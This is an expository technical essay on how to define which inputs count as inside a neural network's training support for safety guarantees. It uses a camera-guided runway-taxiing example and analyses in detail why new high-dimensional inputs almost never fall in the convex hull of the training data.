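# What counts as inside the training support in high-dimensional input spaces

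## What a guarantee limited to the training data must define

In machine learning, the training support is, loosely, the region of possible inputs that a model's training data cover. The data back up the model's output only inside that region, where inputs resemble the training examples. Engineers rely on this distinction whenever they promise that a learned component will work under familiar conditions. If a model's only input is outdoor temperature, with training readings from −5 to 30 degrees, the region is easy to identify. But a camera image consists of hundreds or millions of numbers, and it is far from clear what "cover" means for such inputs, even though a safety proof may depend on it.

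*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) sets out in full a test case in which an aircraft steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing. The camera supplies greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway from each image, and a simple rule turns these estimates into a steering angle. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 16 seconds, from any starting position on the runway and any initial heading within 10 degrees of straight.

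A proof of this requirement can work forward in small steps. A program takes all the positions and headings the aircraft could have now, computes all those it could have a twentieth of a second later, and checks that none lies beyond the runway's edge. A short equation describes the aircraft's motion, but no equation gives the image the camera will take. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the network's output as the true value plus an error, and the program's only information about the camera is a bound on that error. If, for example, the estimated position is never off by more than half a metre, the steering angle at each step lies in a known interval, and the program can compute where the aircraft could go next. Without a bound, the estimate and therefore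 the steering angle could take any value.

A bound that is large enough always exists. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, make this point about their own method, which assumes the worst error within the bound at every moment, and they add that the result is conservative. On the runway, a bound of 20 metres would let the aircraft mistake one edge for the other, and no proof would succeed. A useful bound has to be small, and the data justify a small bound only for images that resemble those on which engineers trained and checked the network. If every training image shows dry asphalt, the data don't justify a small bound for a runway under snow.

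Akinwande and colleagues instead replace the camera with a learned renderer that a program can analyse. Their guarantees hold for the renderer, but they acknowledge that no formal result relates it to the camera, so the same gap remains between the two.

The runway proof is a small instance of what *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls guaranteed safe AI. The framework has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Here the world model is the equation of motion and the bound on the network's error, and the specification is the 10-metre limit. Dalrymple and colleagues ask designers to represent the domain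 in which each piece of a world model applies. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a smaller core specification takes over if they do not. For the error bound, that domain is a set of inputs that someone has to define.

### The three parts of the guarantee

The claim about the network has the form

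*if x is in S, the error at x is at most ε.*

A support-restricted guarantee has three parts: an accept set S, which contains the inputs that count as inside the training support; a membership test, which decides whether a given input belongs to S; and an argument from membership in S to the bound ε.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, prove such a guarantee for a car that finds its position with a dashboard camera. They start from the true states (positions and velocities) at which the training images were taken. They assume that, within a radius r of each training state, moving a distance d away from that state changes the network's error by at most K·d, where K is a bound on the slope. If the error at the training state is e, the error at any state a distance d ≤ r away is therefore at most e + K·d. S consists of all the states for which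 this bound is at most the tolerance ε for at least one training state. With made-up values of e = 0.1 metres, K = 0.2 and ε = 0.5 metres, S includes every state within (0.5 − 0.1)/0.2 = 2 metres of the training state, provided that r is at least 2 metres.

The argument that membership in S bounds the error is sound, but it depends on K, which nobody knows in advance. Dean and colleagues estimate K by sampling densely around each training state, taking the steepest change they observe and adding a margin. A grid whose spacing is a tenth of the radius needs about 10^n points, where n is the number of coordinates. This is about 100 points for the two numbers that describe the aircraft on the runway, but about 10^128 for the 128 pixels of its camera image, so the method is practical only because S is a set of states rather than images.

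This choice makes membership hard to test, because checking whether the car is in S requires its true state, which the network is there to estimate. Dean and colleagues therefore prove membership instead of testing it. They show that if the controller reacts weakly enough to errors, small errors keep the car near its training states, and staying near those states keeps the errors small. In simulation, standard controllers designed without this condition drove the car away from the training data, and both perception and control failed.

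The proof also assumes that the image is a fixed function of the state, though Dean and colleagues expect many of their results to extend to disturbances that shift the network's output only by a bounded amount. In practice, the same aircraft in the same spot produces different images at noon and at dusk, and a set of states cannot include one image and exclude the other. To exclude unfamiliar light or weather, S has to be a set of images, or of something computed from images.

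### Terms for describing the data

The training set is the finite list of labelled inputs to which engineers fitted the model. In the runway example, these are images labelled with measured positions and headings. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training inputs are assumed to be drawn independently. Its density at an input, where a density exists, is the probability per unit volume near that input. Its topological support is the smallest closed set that has probability 1. Equivalently, a point is in the topological support exactly when every neighbourhood of it has positive probability.

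"Dimension" can mean three different numbers. For data points scattered along a wire bent into a corkscrew, the ambient dimension is 3, because each point takes three coordinates to write down. The intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to move about locally within the data, is 1, because the only movement along the wire is forwards or backwards. The affine dimension, that of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data, is 3, because no plane contains the whole corkscrew. If the wire were flattened into a ring on a table top, the affine dimension would drop to 2 and the other two would stay the same.

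*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) distinguishes ambient, intrinsic and affine dimension using a curve that runs around the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. The three dimensions can also differ for images. Akinwande and colleagues compare their renderer for the runway camera with an earlier one that computes all 128 pixels from four numbers, two that describe the aircraft and two for other variation. The earlier renderer's images have ambient dimension 128 and intrinsic dimension at most 4, and their affine dimension could be anything up to 128.

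### Why the textbook definition is not enough

Topological support does not work for S, whether applied to the training set or to the training distribution, although it looks like the natural choice.

If each training input is assigned equal probability, the support by definition contains only those inputs. A new camera image almost never matches a stored one in every pixel, so the guarantee would cover only the recorded flights.

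The topological support of the distribution can be the whole input space. Suppose the camera's electronics add a little Gaussian noise to every pixel. The density at any image is then an average of bell curves, one centred on each possible clean image. A bell curve is positive everywhere, so every image has positive density and lies inside the support, however weak the noise is. (If the camera cuts brightness off at black and white, the support is the set of all images the camera can record.) Suppose the noise is 1% of the brightness range, and an image differs from a clean runway picture by half the range in every pixel. Under the bell curve centred on the clean picture, that image is less dense than the picture by a factor of about e to the power 160,000. It is still inside the support, although no camera will ever produce it by chance.

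More data would not settle where the support ends either. If one draw in a billion from a distribution with a small support is replaced by an image of random pixels, the support becomes the set of all possible images. A training set of 30,000 images, about as many as Dean and colleagues used to train one of their networks, would have about a 99.997% chance of containing no random image. Two distributions with very different supports can therefore produce the same data, and without further assumptions no procedure can tell which one generated it.

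Papers often use "support" to mean something else, or several things at once. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, first describes out-of-support inputs as lying where the training density is zero. The next sentence restates this as a condition on the support of a discrete set of points, explained as the range the points cover. Zero density is a property of the distribution, whereas the support of a discrete set is the set itself, so on a literal reading almost any fresh sample of continuous data would be out of support. The range includes more than the points, and someone still has to choose its boundary.

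In Nzoyem's experiments the ambiguity does no harm, because each has a single input. One of them trains on the lower readings of an air-quality sensor and tests on those above a threshold, so the training range is an interval. With two inputs, the ambiguity can matter. If the training points are spaced evenly around a circle, its centre lies inside both the smallest box around the points and their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages, but there are no data near it. Nzoyem's method sorts inputs into rings by their distance from an anchor point. One experiment uses the average of the training inputs as the anchor, which in the circle example would put the empty centre in the innermost ring.

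### Five tests for a definition

A usable accept set must be larger than the training set but smaller than the set of all images. Its deficit is the part of the training distribution that it wrongly excludes, and its excess is the region outside that distribution that it wrongly includes. Any definition that supports a guarantee must therefore meet five requirements.

1. It accepts fresh draws from the training distribution, all but a small stated fraction of them. An aircraft whose monitor rejects every other image on an ordinary day has no practical use for the guarantee.
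2. It excludes most of what is unlike those draws. The set of all images accepts every fresh draw, so acceptance alone proves nothing. What counts as unlike is partly a matter of judgement: snow, darkness and a dead row of pixels are obvious candidates, but a list of candidates never covers what nobody thought of.
3. Finite data are enough to decide membership. This applies once when engineers fit S to the training set, and again in operation, when the monitor has the new image but not the true state behind it.
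4. The verdict does not change when somebody re-encodes the inputs. Suppose a new state of the aircraft differs from one training state by 1 metre and no angle, and from another by 5 degrees and no distance. Let S contain everything within 0.5 of a training state. With angles in radians, 5 degrees is 0.087 and the new state is inside. With angles in degrees it is outside. Nothing about the runway has changed.
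5. Membership tells the engineer something about error. A region can hold plenty of data and still be one in which the network does badly.

Topological support is preserved under re-encoding, since any continuous and reversible change of coordinates maps the old distribution's support onto the new one's. But it fails on finite data, and it excludes nothing when the images are noisy. Distances to training points are easy to compute, but they depend on the units, as the runway example shows.

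A single error bound ε may not suit the whole of S, because it must be large enough to cover the state with the largest error. Geng and colleagues point out that perception error varies with the state of the system; images blur at high speed, for example. They divide the state space into regions and give each its own bound, which yields smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that vary only with time.

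It is also the requirement that a definition based only on inputs cannot meet. Suppose somebody keeps the runway images, randomly shuffles their position labels and retrains the network. An accept set that depends only on the images does not change, but the network's errors over most of it are now measured in metres. The argument from membership to error therefore needs information besides the location of the inputs. This can be a limit on how fast the error changes from one input to the next, such as Dean and colleagues' slope bound, or a record of errors on labelled images not used in training. Such a record supports a claim about most inputs in S, but not about each one.

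## Why a new input almost never lies in the convex hull of the data

For a model with one input, the obvious set of values to accept is the range of the training data. The convex hull extends this range to any number of inputs. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. With two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points.

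Balestriero and colleagues say that a model interpolates when a new input is in the convex hull of the training set, and extrapolates when it is not. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, practically every new input requires extrapolation. This claim holds for the standard distributions that mathematicians have analysed, and by a much wider margin than Balestriero and colleagues suggest, because the theorem they cite is about a different question.

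### Testing membership

Suppose a model predicts from temperature and wind speed, and its training set has three days: 0 degrees without wind, 20 degrees without wind, and 0 degrees with a wind of 20 km/h. A day with 5 degrees and 5 km/h is in the convex hull because it is a weighted average of the three days, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A day with 15 degrees and 15 km/h is outside, even though each reading is within its own training range. The sum of the two readings is at most 20 for every training day, so it is at most 20 for every weighted average of those days, but it is 30 for the new day.

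A linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints, can test whether any new input lies in the convex hull. Given N training inputs with d coordinates each, it searches for N non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted sum of the training inputs equal the new input. These conditions give d + 1 equations, so if such weights exist, at most d + 1 of them need to be positive. For the runway camera's 128 pixels, at most 129 training images and their weights are enough to prove that a new image is inside. If no such weights exist, there is a hyperplane (the many-dimensional version of a line or plane) with the new input on one side and all the training inputs on the other. The engineer can check either proof with a few lines of arithmetic.

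Changing units also doesn't affect whether a point lies in the convex hull. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit stretches and shifts all the points together, so the same weights still express the point as an average of the training points. But a nonlinear change can move a point out of the hull. Suppose a two-pixel camera produces the training images (0, 1) and (1, 0). The image (0.5, 0.5) is their average, so it is inside the hull. If the camera's software squares every brightness value, the training images don't change, but the new image becomes (0.25, 0.25), which is outside.

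These are respectable properties for an accept set. The hull's weakness is that it leaves out fresh draws from the training distribution.

### A bound from halfspaces

A halfspace is everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself. If x is in the hull, every halfspace that contains x also contains at least one training input. The reason is the same as in the weather example. If all the training inputs score below some value on a weighted sum of their coordinates, all their averages do too, so an x that scores at or above that value cannot be in the hull.

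Now choose any halfspace H that contains x, and let P(H) be the probability that a single draw lands in H. The probability that at least one of N draws lands there is at most N·P(H), so x is in the hull with at most that probability. This is true for every H that contains x, and the smallest P(H) gives the best bound. That smallest value is the halfspace depth of x, also called Tukey depth, and written α(x):

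*probability that x is in the hull of N draws ≤ N·α(x).*

With a single input variable, the depth of a value is the smaller of its two tail probabilities. A temperature that only 1% of days exceed has depth 0.01. With ten training days, the upper bound on the probability that this temperature lies within the training range is 10%, and the exact probability is 9.6%.

Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, proved that the bound is close to the truth in general. Let N(x) be the smallest number of draws for which x has at least an even chance of being in the hull. Then, for every distribution and every point with positive depth,

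*1/2 ≤ α(x)·N(x) ≤ 3d + 1.*

The left half is the bound just derived. For the right half, Hayakawa and colleagues show that the n-th draw multiplies the probability that x is still outside by at most n(1 − α)/(n − d). This factor is below 1 once n exceeds d/α, so each further draw lowers the probability. By the time n reaches 3d/α, the probability is below 1/2^d. The depth therefore determines how much data is needed to within a factor of about 6d. In 100 dimensions that factor is 600, which is small compared with the numbers that follow.

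### A Gaussian in 10 and in 100 dimensions

In a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of a draw from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates that average 1 each, so the distance is typically about √d. The standard deviation of this distance is about 0.7 however large d is, so in 100 dimensions nearly all draws lie between 8 and 12 from the centre.

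Take a draw x at distance 10, and measure how far the other draws reach in the direction of x. Their reach also follows a standard bell curve, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. The reach of x is 10. None of its coordinates need be unusual, yet in its own direction x is an outlier by ten standard deviations. (The same is true of each training point in *its* own direction.)

The halfspace beyond x in that direction has probability Φ(−10), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. No other halfspace containing x has a lower probability, so α(x) = Φ(−10), or about 7.6 × 10^−24. The number of training points N needed for x to have an even chance of lying in the hull is therefore between about 7 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^25. In 10 dimensions, α(x) is Φ(−√10), or about 0.0008, and N is between about 640 and 40,000. Going from 10 to 100 dimensions thus requires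 at least 10^18 times as much data.

Some fresh draws are closer to the centre than √d and therefore deeper, so a bound for a random new input must account for them. Suppose there are a billion training points in 100 dimensions. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 draws lie within 7.3 of the centre. A draw farther out has a depth of at most Φ(−7.3), so its chance of being in the hull is at most 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^−13, or about 1 in 7,000. Adding the two probabilities shows that a fresh draw has a chance of less than 1 in 2,000 of landing in the hull.

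Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, but for Gaussian data this correlation doesn't change the number of training images needed unless it is perfect. Any Gaussian that fills all d dimensions is a standard Gaussian that has been stretched, rotated and shifted, and the hull changes in the same way, so points inside it stay inside. For any such Gaussian on the runway camera's 128 pixels, however smooth its pictures, it takes about 9 × 10^28 training images or more for a typical new image to have an even chance of being in the hull. If all the images lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, the number needed would be somewhere between 22 and about 530. Even a trace of independent noise in every pixel would bring the affine dimension back to 128 and the number needed back to its earlier level.

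Widening the hull by a small margin doesn't help much either. Hayakawa and colleagues also prove their bounds for inputs accepted within a distance ε of the hull. The relevant halfspace then starts ε closer to the centre than x. With a million training points in 100 dimensions, a typical draw has an even chance of being accepted only if Φ(−(10 − ε)) is at least 1 in 2 million. This requires an ε of about 5.1, which is about half the distance from the draw to the centre.

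Training on more varied inputs than the model will receive in use does help. If the training distribution has twice the spread of the deployment distribution in every coordinate, a typical deployment input in 100 dimensions has depth Φ(−5), and the number of training points required drops to between 1.7 million and a billion. The claim that new inputs almost never lie in the hull applies to inputs from the same distribution as the training set. Sampling more widely can avoid the problem, but the hull then also contains many inputs that deployment will never produce.

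### The centre is easy to enclose

The centre of the distribution behaves quite differently. Every halfspace that contains it has probability at least 1/2, so its depth is 1/2. An exact formula by the mathematician J. G. Wendel, dating from the early 1960s, covers any distribution that is symmetric about its centre and whose draws do not line up in special ways:

*probability that the centre is in the hull = 1 − (1/2^(N−1)) · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],*

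where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n.

The formula follows from a counting argument. The centre is outside the hull exactly when some direction makes an acute angle with all N points. Because the distribution is symmetric, the 2^N ways to choose which points to reflect through the centre give equally likely data sets. The N hyperplanes through the centre, one perpendicular to each point, cut the space of directions into cones, and each cone corresponds to one choice that leaves the centre outside. The number of cones is twice the sum in the square brackets, and dividing by 2^N gives the formula. For three points in the plane there are 8 choices, of which 6 leave the centre outside, so the triangle contains the centre with probability 1/4.

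The right-hand side is also the probability of at least d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads or tails comes up at least d times. Each is equally likely to do so, which makes the probability exactly 1/2. In 100 dimensions, the probability is about 1 in 50,000 with 150 points, 1/2 with 200, and about 99.99% with 260.

The convex hull of a few hundred points contains the centre of the distribution, but even 10^22 points are too few for the hull to contain a typical draw. The hull first covers the region around the centre, where data almost never occur. The probability that a draw falls within a distance of 5 of the centre is below 10^−13.

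### All points corners, or a fresh point inside

Theorems about the convex hull of N random points concern one of two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The first is the probability that all N points are corners of the hull, meaning that none lies in the hull of the others. The second is the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of the N points.

The birthday problem has the same structure. In a room of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is just over one half. The chance that a newcomer shares a birthday with one of the 23 is only 6%, and the room would need 253 people for that chance to reach one half. Among N random points, each has a chance of lying in the convex hull of the rest, and if even one does, the points are not all corners of their hull.

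Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, studied how many points can be drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball with all of them likely to be corners of their convex hull. As d grows, the probability that all the points are corners tends to 1 if there are 2^(d/2)·d^(−ε) of them, and to 0 if there are 2^(d/2)·d^(3/4+ε), for any fixed ε > 0. The threshold is thus near 2^(d/2), or about 10^15 for d = 100. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) shows that, for finite d, fewer than √(a·2^d) points in the ball are all corners with probability above 1 − a. For d = 100 and a probability above 99%, that limit is about 10^14 points.

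Balestriero and colleagues quote Bárány and Füredi's result as their Theorem 1, but state it for a new point. They claim that the probability that this point is in the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100 this threshold is about 10^13. It is slightly too low even for the question about corners, since the probability that all N points are corners still tends to 1 when N equals the threshold. Later in the paper they define the corner problem correctly, and then treat Theorem 1 as a result about it.

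A short geometric argument shows which half of the quoted theorem holds. Let the ball have radius 1, and suppose x is in the hull. The halfspace that starts at x and faces away from the centre must contain a training point y. The angle at x between the centre and y is then at least 90 degrees, so x lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to y. This smaller ball has radius at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 1/2^d of the whole. N such balls, one for each training point, cover the hull, so a new point lands in the hull with probability at most N/2^d.

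If N is below 2^(d/2), the probability that a fresh point falls in the hull of N others is below 1/2^(d/2), which tends to 0 as d grows. The claim that a fresh point lies outside the hull when N is below the quoted threshold is therefore correct, but the claim that it lies inside when N is above the threshold is wrong. At N = 2^(d/2), which exceeds the threshold for every d ≥ 2, the probability still tends to 0, not 1. For d = 100, the probability is at most about 10^−15 with 10^15 points, and it is below 1 in 1,000 even with 10^27.

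### The threshold for a fresh point

Peter Pivovarov found the threshold for the ball in 2007. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020) report in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* that the convex hull of N random points goes from filling almost none of the ball to filling almost all of it when N is around d^(d/2). For d = 100, that is 10^100 points.

This number comes from the halfspace bound. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) proves that a random point in a high-dimensional ball is probably close to the surface. Half of all draws lie beyond the radius r = 2^(−1/d), which is 0.993 for d = 100. At that radius, 1 − r² is about 1.39/d. The slice of the ball beyond a point at that radius has a share of the volume that shrinks roughly like (1 − r²)^(d/2), or (1.39/d)^(d/2), so N has to grow roughly like d^(d/2).

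That rate leaves out slower-growing factors, which can be large in absolute terms. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives explicit bounds on the volume of the slice. For d = 100 and r = 0.993, these bounds give a depth of about 4 × 10^−96, which puts N between about 10^95 and 10^98. This is somewhat less than 10^100 but still more than 80 orders of magnitude above the quoted 10^13.

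*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) gives a sharper result that connects the two questions. When N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2) for a fixed positive number x, the hull fills a share e^(−x) of the ball, and a share 1 − e^(−x) of the N points are corners. The two shares add up to 1 because each training point is a new point relative to the others, and it is a corner when it lies outside their hull. In 100 dimensions, the first point that is not a corner appears when N is around 10^15, but the hull fills half the ball, and half the points are not corners, only when N is around 10^95 or more.

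Placing the points carefully would not greatly reduce the number needed. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi attribute the lower bound of d^(d/2) points to Bárány and Füredi's *Approximation of the Sphere by Polytopes Having Few Vertices* (1988), which studies how closely a polytope with a given number of corners can approximate a ball.

Other shapes have lower but still enormous thresholds. For the solid cube, Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved in 1992 that the hull fills almost none of the cube when N is below about 2.14^d and almost all of it when N is above that. For Gaussian training points and a fresh Gaussian point, the threshold grows as e^(d/2), a result that Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues recover from a more general theorem.

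| Distribution of training and new points | Growth of the necessary N | Value of that formula for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | e^(d/2) | 5 × 10^21 |
| Solid cube | 2.14^d | 10^33 |
| Ball | d^(d/2) | 10^100 |
| Ball, as Balestriero and colleagues quote it | 2^(d/2)/d | 10^13 |

The Gaussian entry is smaller than the 7 × 10^22 calculated earlier because the formula omits slower-growing factors. The ball needs far more points than the Gaussian because its edge leaves hardly any room for training points to land farther out than the new point, as Gaussian training points sometimes do.

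The same pattern holds for log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. These include every Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022) report in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* that for all of them, N has to grow almost exponentially with d before a new draw has a real chance of being in the hull. For uniform distributions on convex shapes, the logarithm of the necessary N grows at least about as fast as d and at most as fast as d·log d. The cube and the ball are examples of these two rates.

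The distribution of camera images is certainly not log-concave. A log-concave density has a single peak, whereas images from two different airports may well form two separate clusters. The theorems are therefore only a guide for real images. Balestriero and colleagues also support their claim with experiments, which the misquotation does not affect.

The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that no realistic training set has a hull that contains new inputs. Under the theorem as quoted, 10^13 points would be enough in 100 dimensions, and a determined organisation might collect that many. The corrected figure is 10^95, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will collect that many.

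### When every possible input is a corner

The hull's volume can be a misleading guide to whether it contains a new draw. Consider images of 100 pixels, each black or white at random, so that every image is a corner of a 100-dimensional cube. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid also covered this case, and *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the threshold sample size as about 1.213^d, or roughly 2 × 10^8 images for d = 100. With substantially more images than that, the hull fills nearly the whole cube and so contains almost every greyscale image.

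A new black-and-white image, however, is also a corner of the cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. The image is therefore in the hull only if it exactly matches a training image. With 2 × 10^8 training images, the probability of a match is about 2 × 10^−22. As an accept set, this hull has the largest possible deficit and excess, because it excludes practically everything the training distribution produces and includes practically everything else.

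New points can fall outside the convex hull even in low dimension. If the training points and a new point x all come from a uniform distribution on a circle, the halfspace on the far side of the tangent at x meets the circle only at x. A training point lands exactly there with probability 0, so the depth of x is 0, and so is N·α(x). The new point therefore lies outside the convex hull with probability 1, however many training points there are, although the data have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an affine dimension of only 2.

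By Wendel's formula, four random points on the circle are enough to give its centre an even chance of being in their hull. If 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around the circle, a new point on the circle misses the hull by at most five millionths of the radius, but the linear program still has no solution.

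## What the convex hull result shows about learning, and the replies to it

Balestriero and colleagues studied convex hulls to refute the common belief that a model's accuracy drops when it passes from interpolation to extrapolation. They claim that in high dimensions practically every new input is outside the hull, so a model extrapolates on nearly all of them. Yet models are accurate on new inputs, and on some tasks they do better than people. They conclude that whether inputs are inside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises to inputs it was not trained on.

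Parts of this argument are older. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, also define interpolation and extrapolation by the hull, in an appendix. They remark that for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalising requires extrapolation even when the new inputs come from the training distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary. (Researchers also say that a model "interpolates" when it fits every training label exactly. That is a statement about training error and has nothing to do with the hull.)

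The conclusion follows, but it is narrow. If practically every test input is outside the hull, hull membership cannot separate the inputs a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The argument does not show that models are as accurate outside the hull as inside it, because there are too few inputs inside to compare. It also does not show that models cope with unfamiliar inputs. A new picture of a dry runway and a picture of the same runway under snow are both outside the hull, but good test results on dry runways do not show how well a model handles snow.

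Earlier the same year, Yousefzadeh (2021) distinguished these cases in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*. A classifier trained on pictures of shoes extrapolates moderately when it recognises a new shoe, but it stays within the scope of its training. Finding tumours in liver scans would be outside that scope. Yousefzadeh uses "extrapolation" only for the moderate case, and admits that an exact line between the two is hard to draw. Laura Ruis (2021), in a blog post that reproduces some of Balestriero and colleagues' simulations, suspects that much of the dispute comes from people using the same words for different things.

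### Simulations, and a curve that needs little data

Balestriero and colleagues estimated the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N training points drawn from the same distribution, using 500,000 simulated trials for each estimate. For a Gaussian in two dimensions, about 10 training points give the new point an even chance of being inside. In seven dimensions it takes about 250, so each added dimension multiplies the number needed by roughly 1.9.

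They then separated the effects of ambient, affine and intrinsic dimension. When they confined the Gaussian to a flat four-dimensional subspace, raising the ambient dimension did not change the number of points needed. When they drew the data from a curve around the corners of a simplex, the number rose with the affine dimension, although the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. They concluded that the number grows exponentially with the affine dimension, whatever the intrinsic dimension.

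This is too general, as data on a path along the straight edges of a regular simplex, from corner to corner and back to the start, shows. In 100 dimensions the path has 101 edges. A new point on one edge is in the hull exactly when that edge has training points on both sides of it, because points elsewhere on the simplex cannot contribute to an average that lies on that edge. About 3.7 training points per edge, or some 380 in all, are enough for an even chance that a new point is in the hull. A Gaussian with the same affine dimension needs at least 7 × 10^22, and on a circle no number of points is enough.

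The affine dimension alone therefore does not determine how much data is needed, and for real images that amount can only be found by measurement.

### Test images and their distance from the hull

Balestriero and colleagues measured the share of test images that fall inside the convex hull of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). To vary the dimension, they either cropped patches of increasing size from the centre of each image or blurred and shrank the whole image. The largest versions had 147 pixel values, which is 19% of a full MNIST image, 5% of a CIFAR image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image. In all three datasets, this share fell about exponentially as the dimension grew and was negligible well before the full image size.

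Testing only patches of up to 147 numbers does not weaken the result. If a weighted average of the training images reproduces a new image, the same weights applied to the corresponding training patches reproduce any patch of it. An image whose patch is outside the hull of the training patches is therefore also outside the hull of the full training images.

The share fell at different rates in the three collections. Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to how close each collection is to lying in a low-dimensional flat subspace, which they judge by how few directions account for 90 to 99% of the variance. This could not explain the difference for Gaussian data, where a direction with even slight variation counts as much as any other, but it may partly explain it for photographs, which are not Gaussian.

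One could object that a network classifies the features it computes from an image rather than the raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a layer of 512 numbers in ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 coordinates at random. For comparison, they replaced the network with a random projection, which computes 512 randomly weighted sums of the pixels.

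| Test images in the hull | ResNet18, 10 coordinates | ResNet18, 20 | ResNet18, 30 | Random projection, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% | 0% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% | 22% |

The argument about patches implies that the shares for all 512 coordinates can only be lower. On ImageNet, far fewer test images are inside the hull with the trained network than with random weights, so training does not reliably bring them inside. The 1% is also about what the halfspace bound suggests. With a million training points, about as many as in this experiment, a Gaussian draw at the typical distance from the centre in 30 dimensions has at most a 2% chance of being in the hull.

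These experiments used image classifiers that are now several generations old, but the Gaussian bounds also apply to newer models whose features spread over many dimensions roughly as a Gaussian does.

Yousefzadeh tested full images and found every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 outside the hull. The CIFAR-10 test images were also all outside when each image was represented by the 64 numbers that a trained ResNet computes just before its final layer. In a short follow-up, *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) stresses that 64 dimensions is well below the 100 in Balestriero and colleagues' claim.

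He also measured how far outside the hull the test images are. For each test image, a program searches for the weighted average of the training images that is closest to it. The distance between the two is the test image's distance to the hull. For CIFAR-10, this distance ranges from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter (the largest distance between any two training images) and averages 10%.

The average test image is about 1,360 from the hull. This is only 10% of the training set's diameter, but the diameter makes the distance look small because it reflects two extreme images. At 13,621, it is about 96% of the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture. The average distance between two training images is 4,838, and the distance to the hull is 28% of that. Spread evenly over the image, it is a change of about 25 brightness levels out of 255 in every number. Yousefzadeh found that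 the change needed to reach the hull noticeably alters the object in the picture, so it cannot be dismissed as noise.

Real test images are still closer to the hull than random ones. Yousefzadeh reports that scrambling the pixels of all the images increases the distances by orders of magnitude, and that images of random pixels are even farther out. The direction is plausible, but an increase that large is impossible. The average of all the training images is in the hull, and an image of uniformly random pixel values is about 4,080 from that average, so the random image can be at most about three times as far from the hull as the average test photograph.

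The distance to a hull can be informative even where membership is useless. Yousefzadeh cites his earlier work with Furong Huang, in which they reduced each MNIST image to 100 numbers and measured each test image's distance to the hull of each digit's training images. Those distances were enough to predict the right digit for more than 98.5% of the test images.

### A low-dimensional code that puts test images inside

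In the main reply to Balestriero and colleagues, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), Bonnasse-Gahot accepts their measurements but objects to the space in which they made them. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that the activity of a network's last hidden layer may be high-dimensional yet depend on only a few underlying variables, in which case the hull should be drawn in the space of those variables.

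To find them, he trained several small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He then froze each classifier and trained an autoencoder on that layer's activity. An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, which here had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. He fed the reconstructed activity back into the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost.

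Eight units, and in some cases four, preserved almost all of the classifier's accuracy, and more accurate classifiers needed fewer units. With up to eight units, nearly all the test images had codes inside the convex hull of the training images' codes, but with 16 units, only about half did. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks do interpolate, as Balestriero and colleagues define the term.

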